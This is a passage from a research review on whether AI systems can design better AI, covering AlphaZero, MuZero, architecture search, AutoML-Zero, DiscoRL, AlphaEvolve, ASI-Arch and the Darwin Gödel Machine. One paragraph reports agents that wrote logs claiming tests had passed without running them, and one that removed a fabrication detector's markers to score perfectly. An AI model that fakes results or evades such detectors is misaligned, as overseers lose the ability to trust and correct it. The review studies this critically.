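- a scoring system that gives a clear result even in unfinished positions;
- an input shaped like the 19 × 19 board;
- the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game.

People designed the network's architecture, drawing on research in image recognition, and their choices made AlphaGo much stronger. In tests of different networks on the same games, changing the type of layer added more than 600 points to its Elo rating, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Combining the two networks into one added around another 600.

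AlphaGo Master helps to separate the two effects because it shared AlphaGo Zero's architecture and learning algorithm but began with human games and kept the designed features. In the final comparison, the version that beat Lee Sedol had a rating of 3,739, Master had 4,858 and a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had 5,185. Master was therefore 1,119 points stronger than the Lee Sedol version while still using human knowledge of Go. AlphaGo Zero, which did without that knowledge, was another 327 points stronger and beat Master by 89 games to 11 in a separate match. Differences in training might explain part of either gap. Human knowledge of Go was a limit, but better human choices about learning seem to have contributed more than removing it.

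The next step was towards generality. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which used one algorithm for Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). It was given no knowledge of the games except their rules. Adapting earlier chess programs to any other task took a lot of human work.

MuZero searched for good moves without using the game's rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained a network whose first part turned an observation, such as a picture of the board, into a list of internal numbers. A second part predicted how those numbers would change after a possible move, along with any immediate reward. A third predicted good next moves and the eventual outcome. The numbers didn't have to represent the board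 in a way a person would recognise, as long as the predictions were accurate. MuZero therefore planned with its own model and, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes, used the real game only when it made a move.

MuZero, which was not given the rules of the games, matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It could also play 57 Atari video games without being given a simulator. Its median score on these was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the previous best learning program on 42 of them. More planning helped much less on Atari than in Go, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate. Removing the rules therefore added little strength at Go, but it let the same method work where nobody could supply the rules.

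MuZero still used tree search, a network designed for images and rewards from the games. It also needed 20 billion frames of practice in the main Atari experiment. At every step from AlphaGo to MuZero, human researchers decided what to remove and invented its replacement. The series supports the first premise for particular kinds of knowledge, but we can't tell from it whether an AI designer would have made the same decisions.

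### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the celebrated learning systems still depended on human ingenuity, but in different parts of the system. His main example was the convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across a whole image. People designed it this way because an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He thought that making a network learn this from scratch would multiply the computation needed for training many times over.

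Brooks found the same shift in human work elsewhere. If researchers rely on a larger data set instead of designing a way to recognise colours under different lighting, people have to assemble the images and label them with the right information. They also choose the architecture and training procedure, then design special chips to run the result cheaply. He wanted comparisons between the two approaches to include all of this work and the electricity used.

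Brooks's example of convolution is much less convincing now. Ebtekar and colleagues report that convolutional networks have since largely given way to methods with weaker built-in structure. Learning became practical where Brooks had thought it would take too many resources, as Sutton would have expected. Brooks's broader point still holds, because people designed the replacements too, and a system with less built-in structure usually needs more data.

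Human work can restrict a system less when it moves from hand-written rules to a learning architecture. A hand-written detector for stop signs is useful only for stop signs, while one learning architecture can be trained to recognise signs, faces and tumours. Brooks overlooks this difference when he treats knowledge built into a data set as equivalent to knowledge built into a program. A commenter on his essay suggested a better test, which is whether an assumption rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution passes this test for most photographs, but treating human games as a model of perfect play fails it because it steers the learner away from stronger moves that people never found.

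Designers must also decide how far back to go. The programmer George Hotz, who writes as geohot, agrees that they shouldn't hand-code traffic cones into a self-driving car, but asks why they shouldn't then go further and evolve the driver, or life itself. He would go back only as far as human DNA. Evolution took an enormous amount of computation, and engineers have a working brain to copy, so he favours building counterparts of its main parts. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating that computation, but it depends on the human brain being a good enough design, which supporters of the layered argument doubt.

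### Why human text helped language models

Training on human text made language models more general, although training on human games limited AlphaGo. A network trained on text picks up some knowledge of law, chemistry and programming without a separate training program for each. Ebtekar and colleagues also describe how pre-trained models can learn a new task from examples in their input, without changing their weights. Pre-training gives a model a better inductive bias, or set of initial assumptions about new problems, than random weights would.

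The outcomes differ because Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can generate as many useful games as its computer allows. There is no comparable simulator for contract law or the history of medicine. Text contains observations that people made over centuries, and a model trained without it would need another way to obtain them. Training on data from other models still depends on human text if those models learned from it.

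Human text can still limit a model that only imitates it. Silver and colleagues warned that expert data may cap a system's performance, and their experiment with expert Go moves supports this. Reinforcement learning lets a language model go beyond imitation where an evaluator, such as a proof checker, can identify a better answer. The model starts with what people wrote and then improves on some of it, so removing human text altogether would remove its starting point as well as the limit.

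### Which choices an added layer can take over

Every choice that a layer takes over has to come from some set of options. Google's AutoML-Zero project searched for learning algorithms built from basic mathematics, and its researchers warned, in a line quoted in Freethink's *New AI improves itself through Darwinian-style evolution*, that "you cannot discover what you cannot search for." Human choices sit in six main places:

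| Where the choice sits | What people usually fix | What an added layer can take over | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The kinds of block, their number and how they connect | Most of it, by testing alternatives | Building blocks from which to make the alternatives, and enough computing power to compare them |
| Data | Sources, filters and proportions | Filtering and mixing, and producing data where a simulator or checker exists | Observations of the world, including human text |
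| Objective | The quantity that training minimises | Intermediate objectives that help the system reach a given goal | A reason to prefer one final goal over another |
| Search space | The operations and designs available to the search | Additions to the list, if the layer can write its own code | A starting language and a bias about where to look first |
| Evaluator | The tests and the standard for passing them | New test cases and cheaper approximate tests | A standard outside the system, if anyone is to check that it has improved |
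| Hardware | The chips, memory and connections between machines | Parts of chip design, and software that uses chips better | Factories, electricity and physical limits |

Architecture is the best candidate for automation, because a layer can try an alternative and measure the result. The evaluator is the hardest to automate fully, because a layer that rewrites it also changes what counts as success.

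The first premise is therefore right about assumptions that a machine can replace with something it has learned or found by search, such as the use of human games to learn Go, or convolution. It is wrong if it means that removing all bias would make a system more capable. A system with no preference among the rules that fit its data would do no better than guessing on the next question.

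## Machine search for new architectures and learning algorithms

Automated searches for architectures and learning algorithms test the second premise of the layered argument, that AI systems can make design choices at least as well as people. Several searches have matched or beaten human designs, but their results often depended on the range of designs that people gave them to search.

### The search loop

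Most of these searches follow the same loop as the digit example, which has five steps:

1. Propose a candidate, such as an architecture or a formula for updating weights. The program may alter an earlier candidate at random, or a neural network may write a new one.
2. Train a model with it.
3. Score the model on examples it hasn't seen.
4. Select the candidates to keep.
5. Repeat, using the survivors as starting points or using their scores to train the network that proposes candidates.

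Training the candidates usually takes most of the computing power in a search. If a small model takes ten minutes to train on one chip, training 10,000 candidates on that chip takes about 69 days. Researchers therefore search with small models and short training runs, then check whether the best candidates also do well at larger sizes. Scores also vary by chance, so the winning score in a large search is often partly due to luck.

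A machine search can produce a high-scoring design because it searches well or because people gave it good options to choose from. One way to tell is to give the same budget to a program that picks candidates at random from the same options. If the random picks score nearly as well, most of the quality came from the people who chose the options.

### Architecture search and random picks

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google popularized architecture search with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). One network, the controller, wrote descriptions of image-recognition networks by choosing settings such as the number and size of the pattern detectors in each layer. The system trained each network and used its accuracy on images withheld from training as the controller's reward. After the system had trained 12,800 networks, running 800 graphics chips at once, the best design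 misclassified 3.65% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. That was about as good as the best human designs of the time.

The controller chose settings for convolutional layers, which people had invented. Many later searches automated even less of the design, because they produced one small block and people decided how to stack copies of it.

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared random search with DARTS, a leading search method. Their program chose architectures at random and reduced the computation needed to evaluate them by having them share one set of weights. On CIFAR-10, its error rate was within about a tenth of a percentage point of DARTS's published result. It slightly beat DARTS at predicting text.

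Random picking can do this well only if the list of options is already full of good designs. The elaborate search methods added little to what the human-made search space already supplied, although the machine did find architectures that people might never have designed by hand.

### Starting from basic mathematics

AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google presented in 2020, gave the search far fewer ready-made parts. Each candidate was a short program with three functions, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from examples. The functions began empty, and the search filled them with instructions from a list of about 65 mathematical operations, which included no network layers or gradients.

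In each round, the search drew a few programs from its population, copied the best one, altered the copy at random and discarded the oldest program in the population. The tasks were small, such as telling two kinds of object apart in shrunken photographs. The search first found linear models and then a two-layer neural network that learned by gradient descent. Later versions scaled their gradients to a standard size and averaged their weights over training. The best program was right about 84% of the time, compared with 82% for a two-layer network designed by people.

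The search required an enormous number of attempts. Real and colleagues estimated that acceptable programs could be as rare as one in a trillion even for a trivial task. One processor core testing 10,000 candidates a second needs about three years to test a trillion. If each test took ten minutes, the same core would need 19 million years. This kind of search is therefore practical only when testing a candidate takes a tiny fraction of a second.

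The search found gradient descent from basic mathematics, which is good evidence that a search doesn't need people to build in their best ideas. But researchers already knew gradient descent and the main refinements the search added to it. People also chose the tasks, the score, the three-function form and the operations, which included the matrix multiplication that neural networks rely on.

### A learning rule inside a neural network

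AutoML-Zero made random changes, so each test showed whether a change had helped but not what to change next. Researchers at Google DeepMind (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025) instead used gradient descent to find a reinforcement learning rule, which they called DiscoRL.

Designers of reinforcement learning algorithms normally decide what an agent should predict, such as how much reward will follow an action, and write a formula for learning from those predictions. DiscoRL agents make extra predictions whose meaning nobody has specified. A second network, the meta-network, takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets for the agent to move towards. It starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first.

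In simplified form, let θ be the agent's weights and φ the meta-network's. The agent takes an ordinary gradient descent step, except that the meta-network defines the loss L:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L(θ(old); φ)

The computer then measures the updated agent's reward, R, and works out how R would change if the meta-network's weights changed slightly:

φ(new) = φ(old) + β · ∇R(θ(new))

Here η and β are step sizes, and the second slope is with respect to φ because changing φ would have changed the agent's update. Oh and colleagues ran this process on a large population of agents that played different games but shared one meta-network. They then froze the meta-network and used it to train new agents.

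Their first rule, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games. A summary of the *Nature* article, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), gives its Atari score as 13.86, higher than the scores of earlier hand-designed rules. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. Other games are a better test of generality, because the rule came from these same Atari games. Oh and colleagues report that it also did well in games it had not been trained on, including some with very different observations and actions. A second rule, Disco103, came from a wider set of 103 games and performed even better.

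Outside tests are fewer and less favorable. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared Disco103 with DQN, a hand-designed algorithm that DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015. Gaspard trained five agents per method on each of six games. Disco103 had the higher average on Q*bert (874 to 409) and Seaquest (441 to 389), although the Seaquest gap is small compared with the spread between agents. DQN was ahead on the other four games. These agents were small networks that mostly read the console's memory instead of the screen, and they trained for 4 million steps, whereas DeepMind's Atari evaluation used 200 million. The result doesn't overturn DeepMind's, but Disco103's advantage may not extend to small agents with little training.

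*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tested Disco103 on tasks where several agents learn together. Disco103 behaved differently from MAPPO, a standard hand-designed algorithm, when its partners adapted. A sweep of 432 runs over learning rates and another setting didn't explain the difference, and in the two tasks reported, tuning those settings barely changed Disco103's results. This suggests that the difference comes from the rule itself. Because the rule consists of a network's weights, it is harder for people to adjust than a formula.

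DiscoRL has a better claim to having found a new principle than the architecture searches do. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a forerunner of the project, had called it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to basic concepts such as the value function, the usual prediction of future reward. Oh and colleagues found that DiscoRL's extra predictions carried information about large rewards in the near future and about how varied the agent's later choices would be. Researchers had studied both quantities before, but nobody had told the agents to predict them. It remains uncertain how much better this approach is than other automated ones. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) noted a "severe lack of comparison" between methods.

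People still chose the agents' networks, the method of updating them and the 103 training games with their rewards. Producing Disco103 also took a lot of computing power, with 2,048 of Google's TPU cores running for 60 hours.

### Replacing the games as well

In his main experiment, Gaspard tried to remove one of those human choices, the training games, by generating games from random neural networks. Each game had a state of 32 numbers and four possible actions. One random network determined how actions changed the state. Two more determined the reward, one by favouring a particular action in each state and the other by scoring the state that followed. He then used the DiscoRL method to train a new learning rule, also called GREMLIN, on 16 of these games.

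On all 26 games tested, including the six designed by people, the new rule trained better agents than its random starting version did. On LunarLander, where an agent has to land a spacecraft, the average score rose from −185 to 47. DQN scored 188 on LunarLander and beat GREMLIN on all six human-designed games.

GREMLIN shows that a learning rule can improve by practising on games that no person could recognise, and that the improvement carries over to ordinary games. Gaspard had only one training run and far less computing power than DeepMind, so the result doesn't show that generated games are as good as human ones. He also relied on a human-designed algorithm to select the games, keeping one only if a version of DQN could learn to do better in it than simple repeated actions.

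### AlphaEvolve

Language models changed the first step of the loop. A random change to a program usually breaks it, whereas a model trained on human code can suggest changes that make sense. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a DeepMind system that uses Gemini models to propose changes:

1. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result.
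2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program to improve and several others as examples, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
3. A Gemini model writes a change to the code.
4. The computer runs the changed program and scores it.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the program and its score for later rounds.

The first version of AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many suggestions quickly and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. It needed only thousands of suggestions, while its predecessor, FunSearch, had needed millions, so it could use around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. Much of this efficiency comes from human knowledge that AutoML-Zero had left out, which the Gemini models learned from the human code and mathematics in their training data.

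AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications. It works for complex numbers. The usual method needs 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 matrices, and applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

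Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 saves about 2%, but the saving grows when a program repeatedly splits large matrices into 4 × 4 grids. Matrices with 4,096 rows and columns can be split six times, and (48/49)⁶ is about 0.88, so the new method needs 12% fewer multiplications. A computer wouldn't necessarily finish 12% sooner, because additions and moving data also take time.

Anyone can check that the method is correct, so it is stronger evidence than a benchmark score. The method is still an improvement within Strassen's approach. Novikov and colleagues report better algorithms for 14 matrix multiplication problems in all. They also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and it matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

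AlphaEvolve reached the 48-multiplication method through an extra layer, by writing a search program that then found the method. Novikov and colleagues found that different problems called for different arrangements. They suspected that writing the solution directly works better when it is highly symmetric, and that writing a search program works better otherwise. This is useful evidence for the layered argument because the extra layer sometimes helped, but it wasn't always an advantage, and the user could choose whether to include it.

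### AlphaEvolve's effect on Google's own models

DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve on the software that trains Gemini, including kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*, a news summary on DeepLearning.AI, gives these results:

- A kernel for multiplying matrices ran 23% faster on average than with rules that experts had written.
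- This cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- Another kernel made attention, the part of a transformer that uses information from earlier tokens, 32% faster.
- Better scheduling recovered 0.7% of Google's total computing resources.

The first two figures are consistent if the improved kernel accounted for only about 5% of the training time, since a large speedup in so small a component shortens the whole run only slightly. AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the model family it depends on, but the improved kernel performs the same calculation as before, so it doesn't make the trained model more intelligent.

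Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year after the system's launch, states that one of the system's circuit designs is now part of the next generation of TPUs. It also reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing a chip's fast temporary storage, while similar work had taken people months. These are the company's own accounts of successful projects, and they don't include how many projects failed.

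The general method doesn't depend on AlphaEvolve, Google's private system. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source equivalent that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

The evaluator remains the main human contribution, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) confirms that the user typically supplies it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards the evaluator needed to lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out only after seeing the results. Novikov and colleagues also rule out tasks that need manual experiments. The search can therefore do much of the work of finding a faster kernel, but much less of the work on a question where people can't yet write down what a good answer is.

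### ASI-Arch

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied language models directly to architecture design. Their system, ASI-Arch, searched for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention keeps a running summary instead, so the computation only doubles, but the summary may lose information.

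One language model proposes an architecture and writes its code, using past results and a library of ideas from about 100 papers written by people. Other models check the proposal, fix errors and analyse the results. Each design's score gives equal weight to its improvement in training loss, its improvement on benchmarks and a language model's rating of the design.

ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments with models of 20 million parameters. In 1,350 of them, the model beat DeltaNet, the human design that the search started from. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of the new designs with 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art in their own comparison. They then trained five with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The whole project used about 20,000 GPU-hours.

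The scores at the largest size, in percent, were:

| Design | Eight tests used during the search | Six new tests | All 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (human) | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Mamba2 (human) | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best ASI-Arch design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| Average of the five ASI-Arch designs | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that the best design's gain over DeltaNet, 0.97 points, is nearly three times Mamba2's. Most of that gain comes from tests that the search had used to choose designs, where it is 1.52 points, compared with only 0.25 on the new tests. Some of the difference may come from the tests themselves, but we would also expect it if the search had partly fitted its designs to the tests it had used. The comparison also lacks margins of error, which matter for gains this small.

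All the models trained on the same number of tokens, but the five machine-found designs were slower. In the time each took to train, DeltaNet could have processed 21% to 48% more tokens. The new designs also needed at least 42% more memory. Giving each design the same computing time would be a fairer test for anyone choosing an architecture, and the advantage might then shrink or disappear.

The figure of 105 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Many of the designs are closely related, and some share a name. The number of successes grew in nearly a straight line with the number of experiments, from which Xu and colleagues infer that more computing power reliably brings more discoveries. But repeated draws with a fixed chance of success would also produce a straight line. About three-quarters of the first proposals beat DeltaNet, so beating it at a small size can't have been very difficult.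 Comparing the designs with unselected proposals from the same language model would show how much the search added, as Li and Talwalkar's comparison with random picks did for earlier methods.

Xu and colleagues compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolutionary coding agent, giving each 120 attempts. ASI-Arch produced a usable design in 37% of attempts and OpenEvolve in 8%. ASI-Arch's best training loss was 6.4% below DeltaNet's, while OpenEvolve's was 0.9% below. Both systems used the same language model, so this gap came from the human-designed process around it.

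ASI-Arch turned its findings into general rules and tested them on three other families of architecture. At 340 million parameters, the average score rose by 0.35 points for Mamba2, 0.14 for HGRN2 and 2.05 for GLA. The ideas did transfer, but mostly to GLA, which is the most similar to DeltaNet and started with the lowest score. Even after its gain, GLA scored slightly below the unmodified versions of the other two.

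The ideas behind ASI-Arch's designs came mostly from people. A language model classified the source of each idea and attributed 51.7% to human papers, 38.2% to the system's earlier experiments and 10.1% to original thought. Among the 105 best designs, it attributed only 6.6% of the ideas to original thought. These designs were better variants of a known type of model, and mostly combined gates and convolutions, which researchers already used, in new arrangements.

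The system's rules may also have made a larger discovery less likely. It discarded any design whose training loss fell more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the model had access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. This is a sensible precaution against a common bug, but it would also have discarded a real improvement of that size. People had set this limit in advance, along with the training data, the optimiser, the tests and the requirement that designs use linear attention or something that needs nearly as little compute.

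### Machine-found parts in large language models

Some large language models use an activation function found by machine search. An activation function is a simple formula that a network applies to the numbers passing through it. In 2017 Prajit Ramachandran, Zoph and Le searched through combinations of basic functions and selected x · σ(βx), which they called Swish. Here σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama models later used a version of Swish called SwiGLU. Other researchers had already proposed the formula with β = 1, which is the form these models use. The search rediscovered it independently and helped to popularise it.

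Google has adopted kernels and a circuit design produced by AlphaEvolve, but these make models run more efficiently without changing what kind of model they are. Companies publish little about the architecture of their strongest models, so some may contain parts found by machine search that outsiders don't know about.

It is easier to show that machines can search more widely than people than to show that they can find better designs. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, argues that AI can search a larger space of learning algorithms than researchers can explore by hand. A larger space is useful only if it contains better designs and the evaluation can distinguish them from worse ones. AutoML-Zero searched a huge space, but most of what it found was already in textbooks.

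Better variants can still add up to large gains. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year. They attribute this mostly to many small changes, and partly to breakthroughs such as the transformer. About 110 changes that each saved 1% would together produce a threefold reduction. Automated search could supply many such changes without finding a new principle, but the savings would have to hold when engineers combine the changes in one large model.

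## Systems that rewrite their own improvement process

Most of the automated searches described so far found better architectures or learning rules but got no better at searching. The layered argument depends on each new system being better than its predecessor at designing the next one.

### A test for recursion

Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on whether the system has to get better at improving itself. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls a system recursive if it modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised version both for later tasks and for further modifications. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined the term more narrowly, as self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. An agent that has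 rewritten its own code 80 times meets the first definition, but it meets Yudkowsky's only if the later versions are better at rewriting.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, recommend a direct way to find out, which they call a swap test. They use "improver" for the procedure that proposes changes. The test gives an early improver and a later one the same starting system and the same budget, then compares the successors they produce. Let g(s, I) be the average gain when improver I works on system s. The later improver is better, at least for that system, if

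g(s, later improver) > g(s, earlier improver)

Rising scores during a run aren't enough to show that the improver is getting better, because the system it works on changes too. Suppose that any improver, good or bad, gains 10 points when it works on system A and 80 points when it works on system B. If the early improver works on A and the later one on B, the later one will look eight times as good although the two are equal. Gains may also shrink as a system approaches a perfect score, even while its improver is getting better. Repeating the run doesn't help if each improver is always paired with the same system.

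Researchers rarely run the swap test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies found by searching for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants. Of these, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, and 23 of the 26 reported a related comparison, which usually favoured the new method. Only four gave an earlier and a later improver identical starting points and matching budgets. The other claims may still be true, but their experiments don't show whether the improver was better or the system was easier to improve.

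### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known experiment of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in 2025. Its name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The Darwin version replaces the proof with a test. Li and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The archive starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files.
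2. The system picks an agent from the archive as a parent.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark problems, proposes a new feature or way of working, and edits its own code to add it. The result is a child agent.
4. The child attempts benchmark problems.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive and may become a parent later.

An agent in the archive can have several children, so the agents form a family tree. A child that scores badly can still join the archive and may later become a useful ancestor. In the published experiments, the procedure ran for 80 iterations and produced one agent per iteration. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the edits, and its weights never changed.

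The starting agent solved 20% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues from GitHub. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, which tests coding in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The agents had added features that a human engineer would recognise. They learned to view selected lines instead of whole files, to replace an exact piece of text instead of rewriting a file, and to try again when an edit was empty or changed only the tests. They also summarised long histories to save space. Some wrote several solutions to a problem and had a model choose among them. That last change uses more computing power per problem, and the extra computing power may explain part of the higher score.

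The implementation mattered as much as the idea. Two agents in the SWE-bench run tried to make editing more precise, but one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%. This is a good reason to keep many versions, since the first attempt at a sound idea may fail.

### What the comparison runs establish

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench score | Polyglot score (50 problems) |
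|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| One fixed agent makes all the changes | 39% | 28% |
| Parents chosen greedily | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive to branch from | 23% | 14% |

Li and colleagues argue that self-modification contributed to the result, because the version with a fixed improver did worse than the full system. But that version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so ordinary repeated search could account for most of the improvement. The archive made a larger difference. Without it, self-modifying agents gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot.

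The remaining 11 points on SWE-bench are evidence that letting the improver change helped over the whole run. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that whether later improvers were better is a separate question. The run with a fixed improver produced different agents, so the two improvers were not working on the same systems. A swap test would have the first agent and the best final agent each modify the same code for the same number of attempts, then compare the results.

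In the full system, 51.3% of the agents produced for SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when a fixed agent made the changes. This suggests that the evolving agents made fewer damaging edits and so wasted fewer attempts. However, the figure was also only 32.5% in the version without an archive, even though its agents modified themselves. Self-modification alone doesn't seem to have made the edits safer.

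Chen, Zhu and Zheng also calculate how much luck can inflate the winning score in a search where no change helps. If a system tests 99 such changes and accepts each one that beats the best score so far, it will accept about four on average. The final score will exceed the starting score by about 2.5 times the typical error in a single score. For an agent that solves 14% of 50 problems, that error is about 5 points, so luck alone could produce an apparent gain of about 12 points. The calculation assumes the errors are independent, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents all faced the same problems, so luck probably inflated their winning score by less.

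The Polyglot results fit this pattern. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 problems used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller test exaggerated its improvement over the starting agent, which was 24 points on those 50 problems and 16.5 points on the full benchmark.

### Transfer and faked tests

Improvements that suit only one benchmark or one model would be of little use to later generations. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent transferred less well, raising the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%. The first result also suggests that the changes could transfer between models, since the Polyglot tests used OpenAI's o3-mini and the SWE-bench tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly by running an evolved agent with other models, and it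 kept its advantage over the starting agent.

These tests show that the finished agents were useful elsewhere, but not whether they would be better at improving some other program. Both benchmarks are also about code. An agent that gets better at editing software has an unusual advantage in redesigning itself, because its own scaffold is software. There would be no reason to expect the same benefit from improving an agent's knowledge of chemistry.

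Zhang and colleagues also recorded agents that faked test results. One agent wrote a log showing that its software tests had run and passed, when it had never run them. The researchers then tried to use the system to reduce such fabrication, but one agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that their detector used to identify it. The researchers discovered this because they could inspect the agent's code and ancestry. Without such checks, the system could have adopted that agent as a parent.

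### MetaAI-Mini

Repeating the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment is expensive because each new agent must work on whole software projects. Li and colleagues therefore designed MetaAI-Mini, a small version to accompany their "human-seeded, AI-expanded" pattern. A language model rewrites a program that solves coding exercises, and the system keeps the new program only if it solves more exercises than the old one. The default is five generations on ten exercises from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems.

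Li and colleagues published the code and instructions but no results from a language model, so MetaAI-Mini is a plan for an experiment and provides no evidence that recursive design works. Even a successful run would be hard to interpret, because with only ten exercises, a program could raise its score by 10 percentage points by solving one more by chance. The system also keeps only the current best program, although a broad archive was important in the comparison runs above.

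Li and colleagues accept that the Darwin Gödel Machine's results don't establish full recursive self-improvement or AGI. They regard the system as evidence that recursive design is feasible in software, but reject any inference that an intelligence explosion is imminent.

### Changing how the system improves

Researchers have since changed the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed procedure for choosing parents and managing the archive. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of editing an improvement method back to EURISKO, an early-1980s program that represented its own rules of thumb as code and rewrote them. EURISKO depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules.

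The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead chooses parents by how well their descendants perform, because an agent with a good score may produce descendants that perform poorly. The Mendel Gödel Machine gives an agent information from another branch of the family tree by comparing how it and an agent from that branch handled the same problem. Zhou and colleagues describe this structure as a graph, since a new version can learn from more than one line of ancestors. In both designs, people devised the improved search method.

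*Hyperagents* (2026) goes further by making the method of improvement editable. It extends the Darwin Gödel Machine with agents that each combine, in a single program, a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that proposes changes. The meta agent can rewrite itself as well as the task agent, so one generation can alter how the next makes its changes. The design also applies beyond coding. In terms of the layered argument, this avoids building a separate designer for each level, because the same program can change both.

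Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that letting a system edit its own improvement process doesn't guarantee improvement. A meta agent could adopt a worse way of proposing changes and pass it on to its descendants. The useful test is again whether a later meta agent produces better successors than an earlier one from the same starting point.

All these systems keep the model's weights fixed, which may limit how much they can improve. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) includes a complete log of 13 rounds of changes to the scaffold around a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B. The system proposed two changes in each round and kept at most one. The first three changes it kept raised the average score on 48 tasks from 15.6% to 22.5%, with successive gains of 4.8, 1.7 and 0.4 percentage points. It kept no changes from the next two rounds.

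The score later rose to 30.5%, though the same scaffold scored only 26.9% after the researchers let the model process more text at once. They removed changes to see which ones mattered, and found that the important ones were a file of lessons from the second round and new tools from rounds 6, 8 and 13. Gains came irregularly, and the last change was one of the most useful. There is no sign in the log that the process was speeding up.

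### A-Evolve-Training

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that worked on a model's weights instead of a scaffold. It automated the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter language model. The researchers entered the system in an NVIDIA competition in which everyone started from the same Nemotron model and tried to improve its performance on logic puzzles.

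The system ran for four rounds over several weeks, with no human intervention between the initial setup and the final entry. A round worked as follows:

1. The system made eight copies of a workspace that people had prepared and checked. It contained the original model and the code for producing data, training and evaluation.
2. Eight identical coding agents each took one copy. One kept the standard recipe to measure random variation, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as a new mix of data.
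3. The agents trained their models, dealt with any failures and recorded the results.
4. Another agent summarised the findings and looked up the scores on the competition's public leaderboard.
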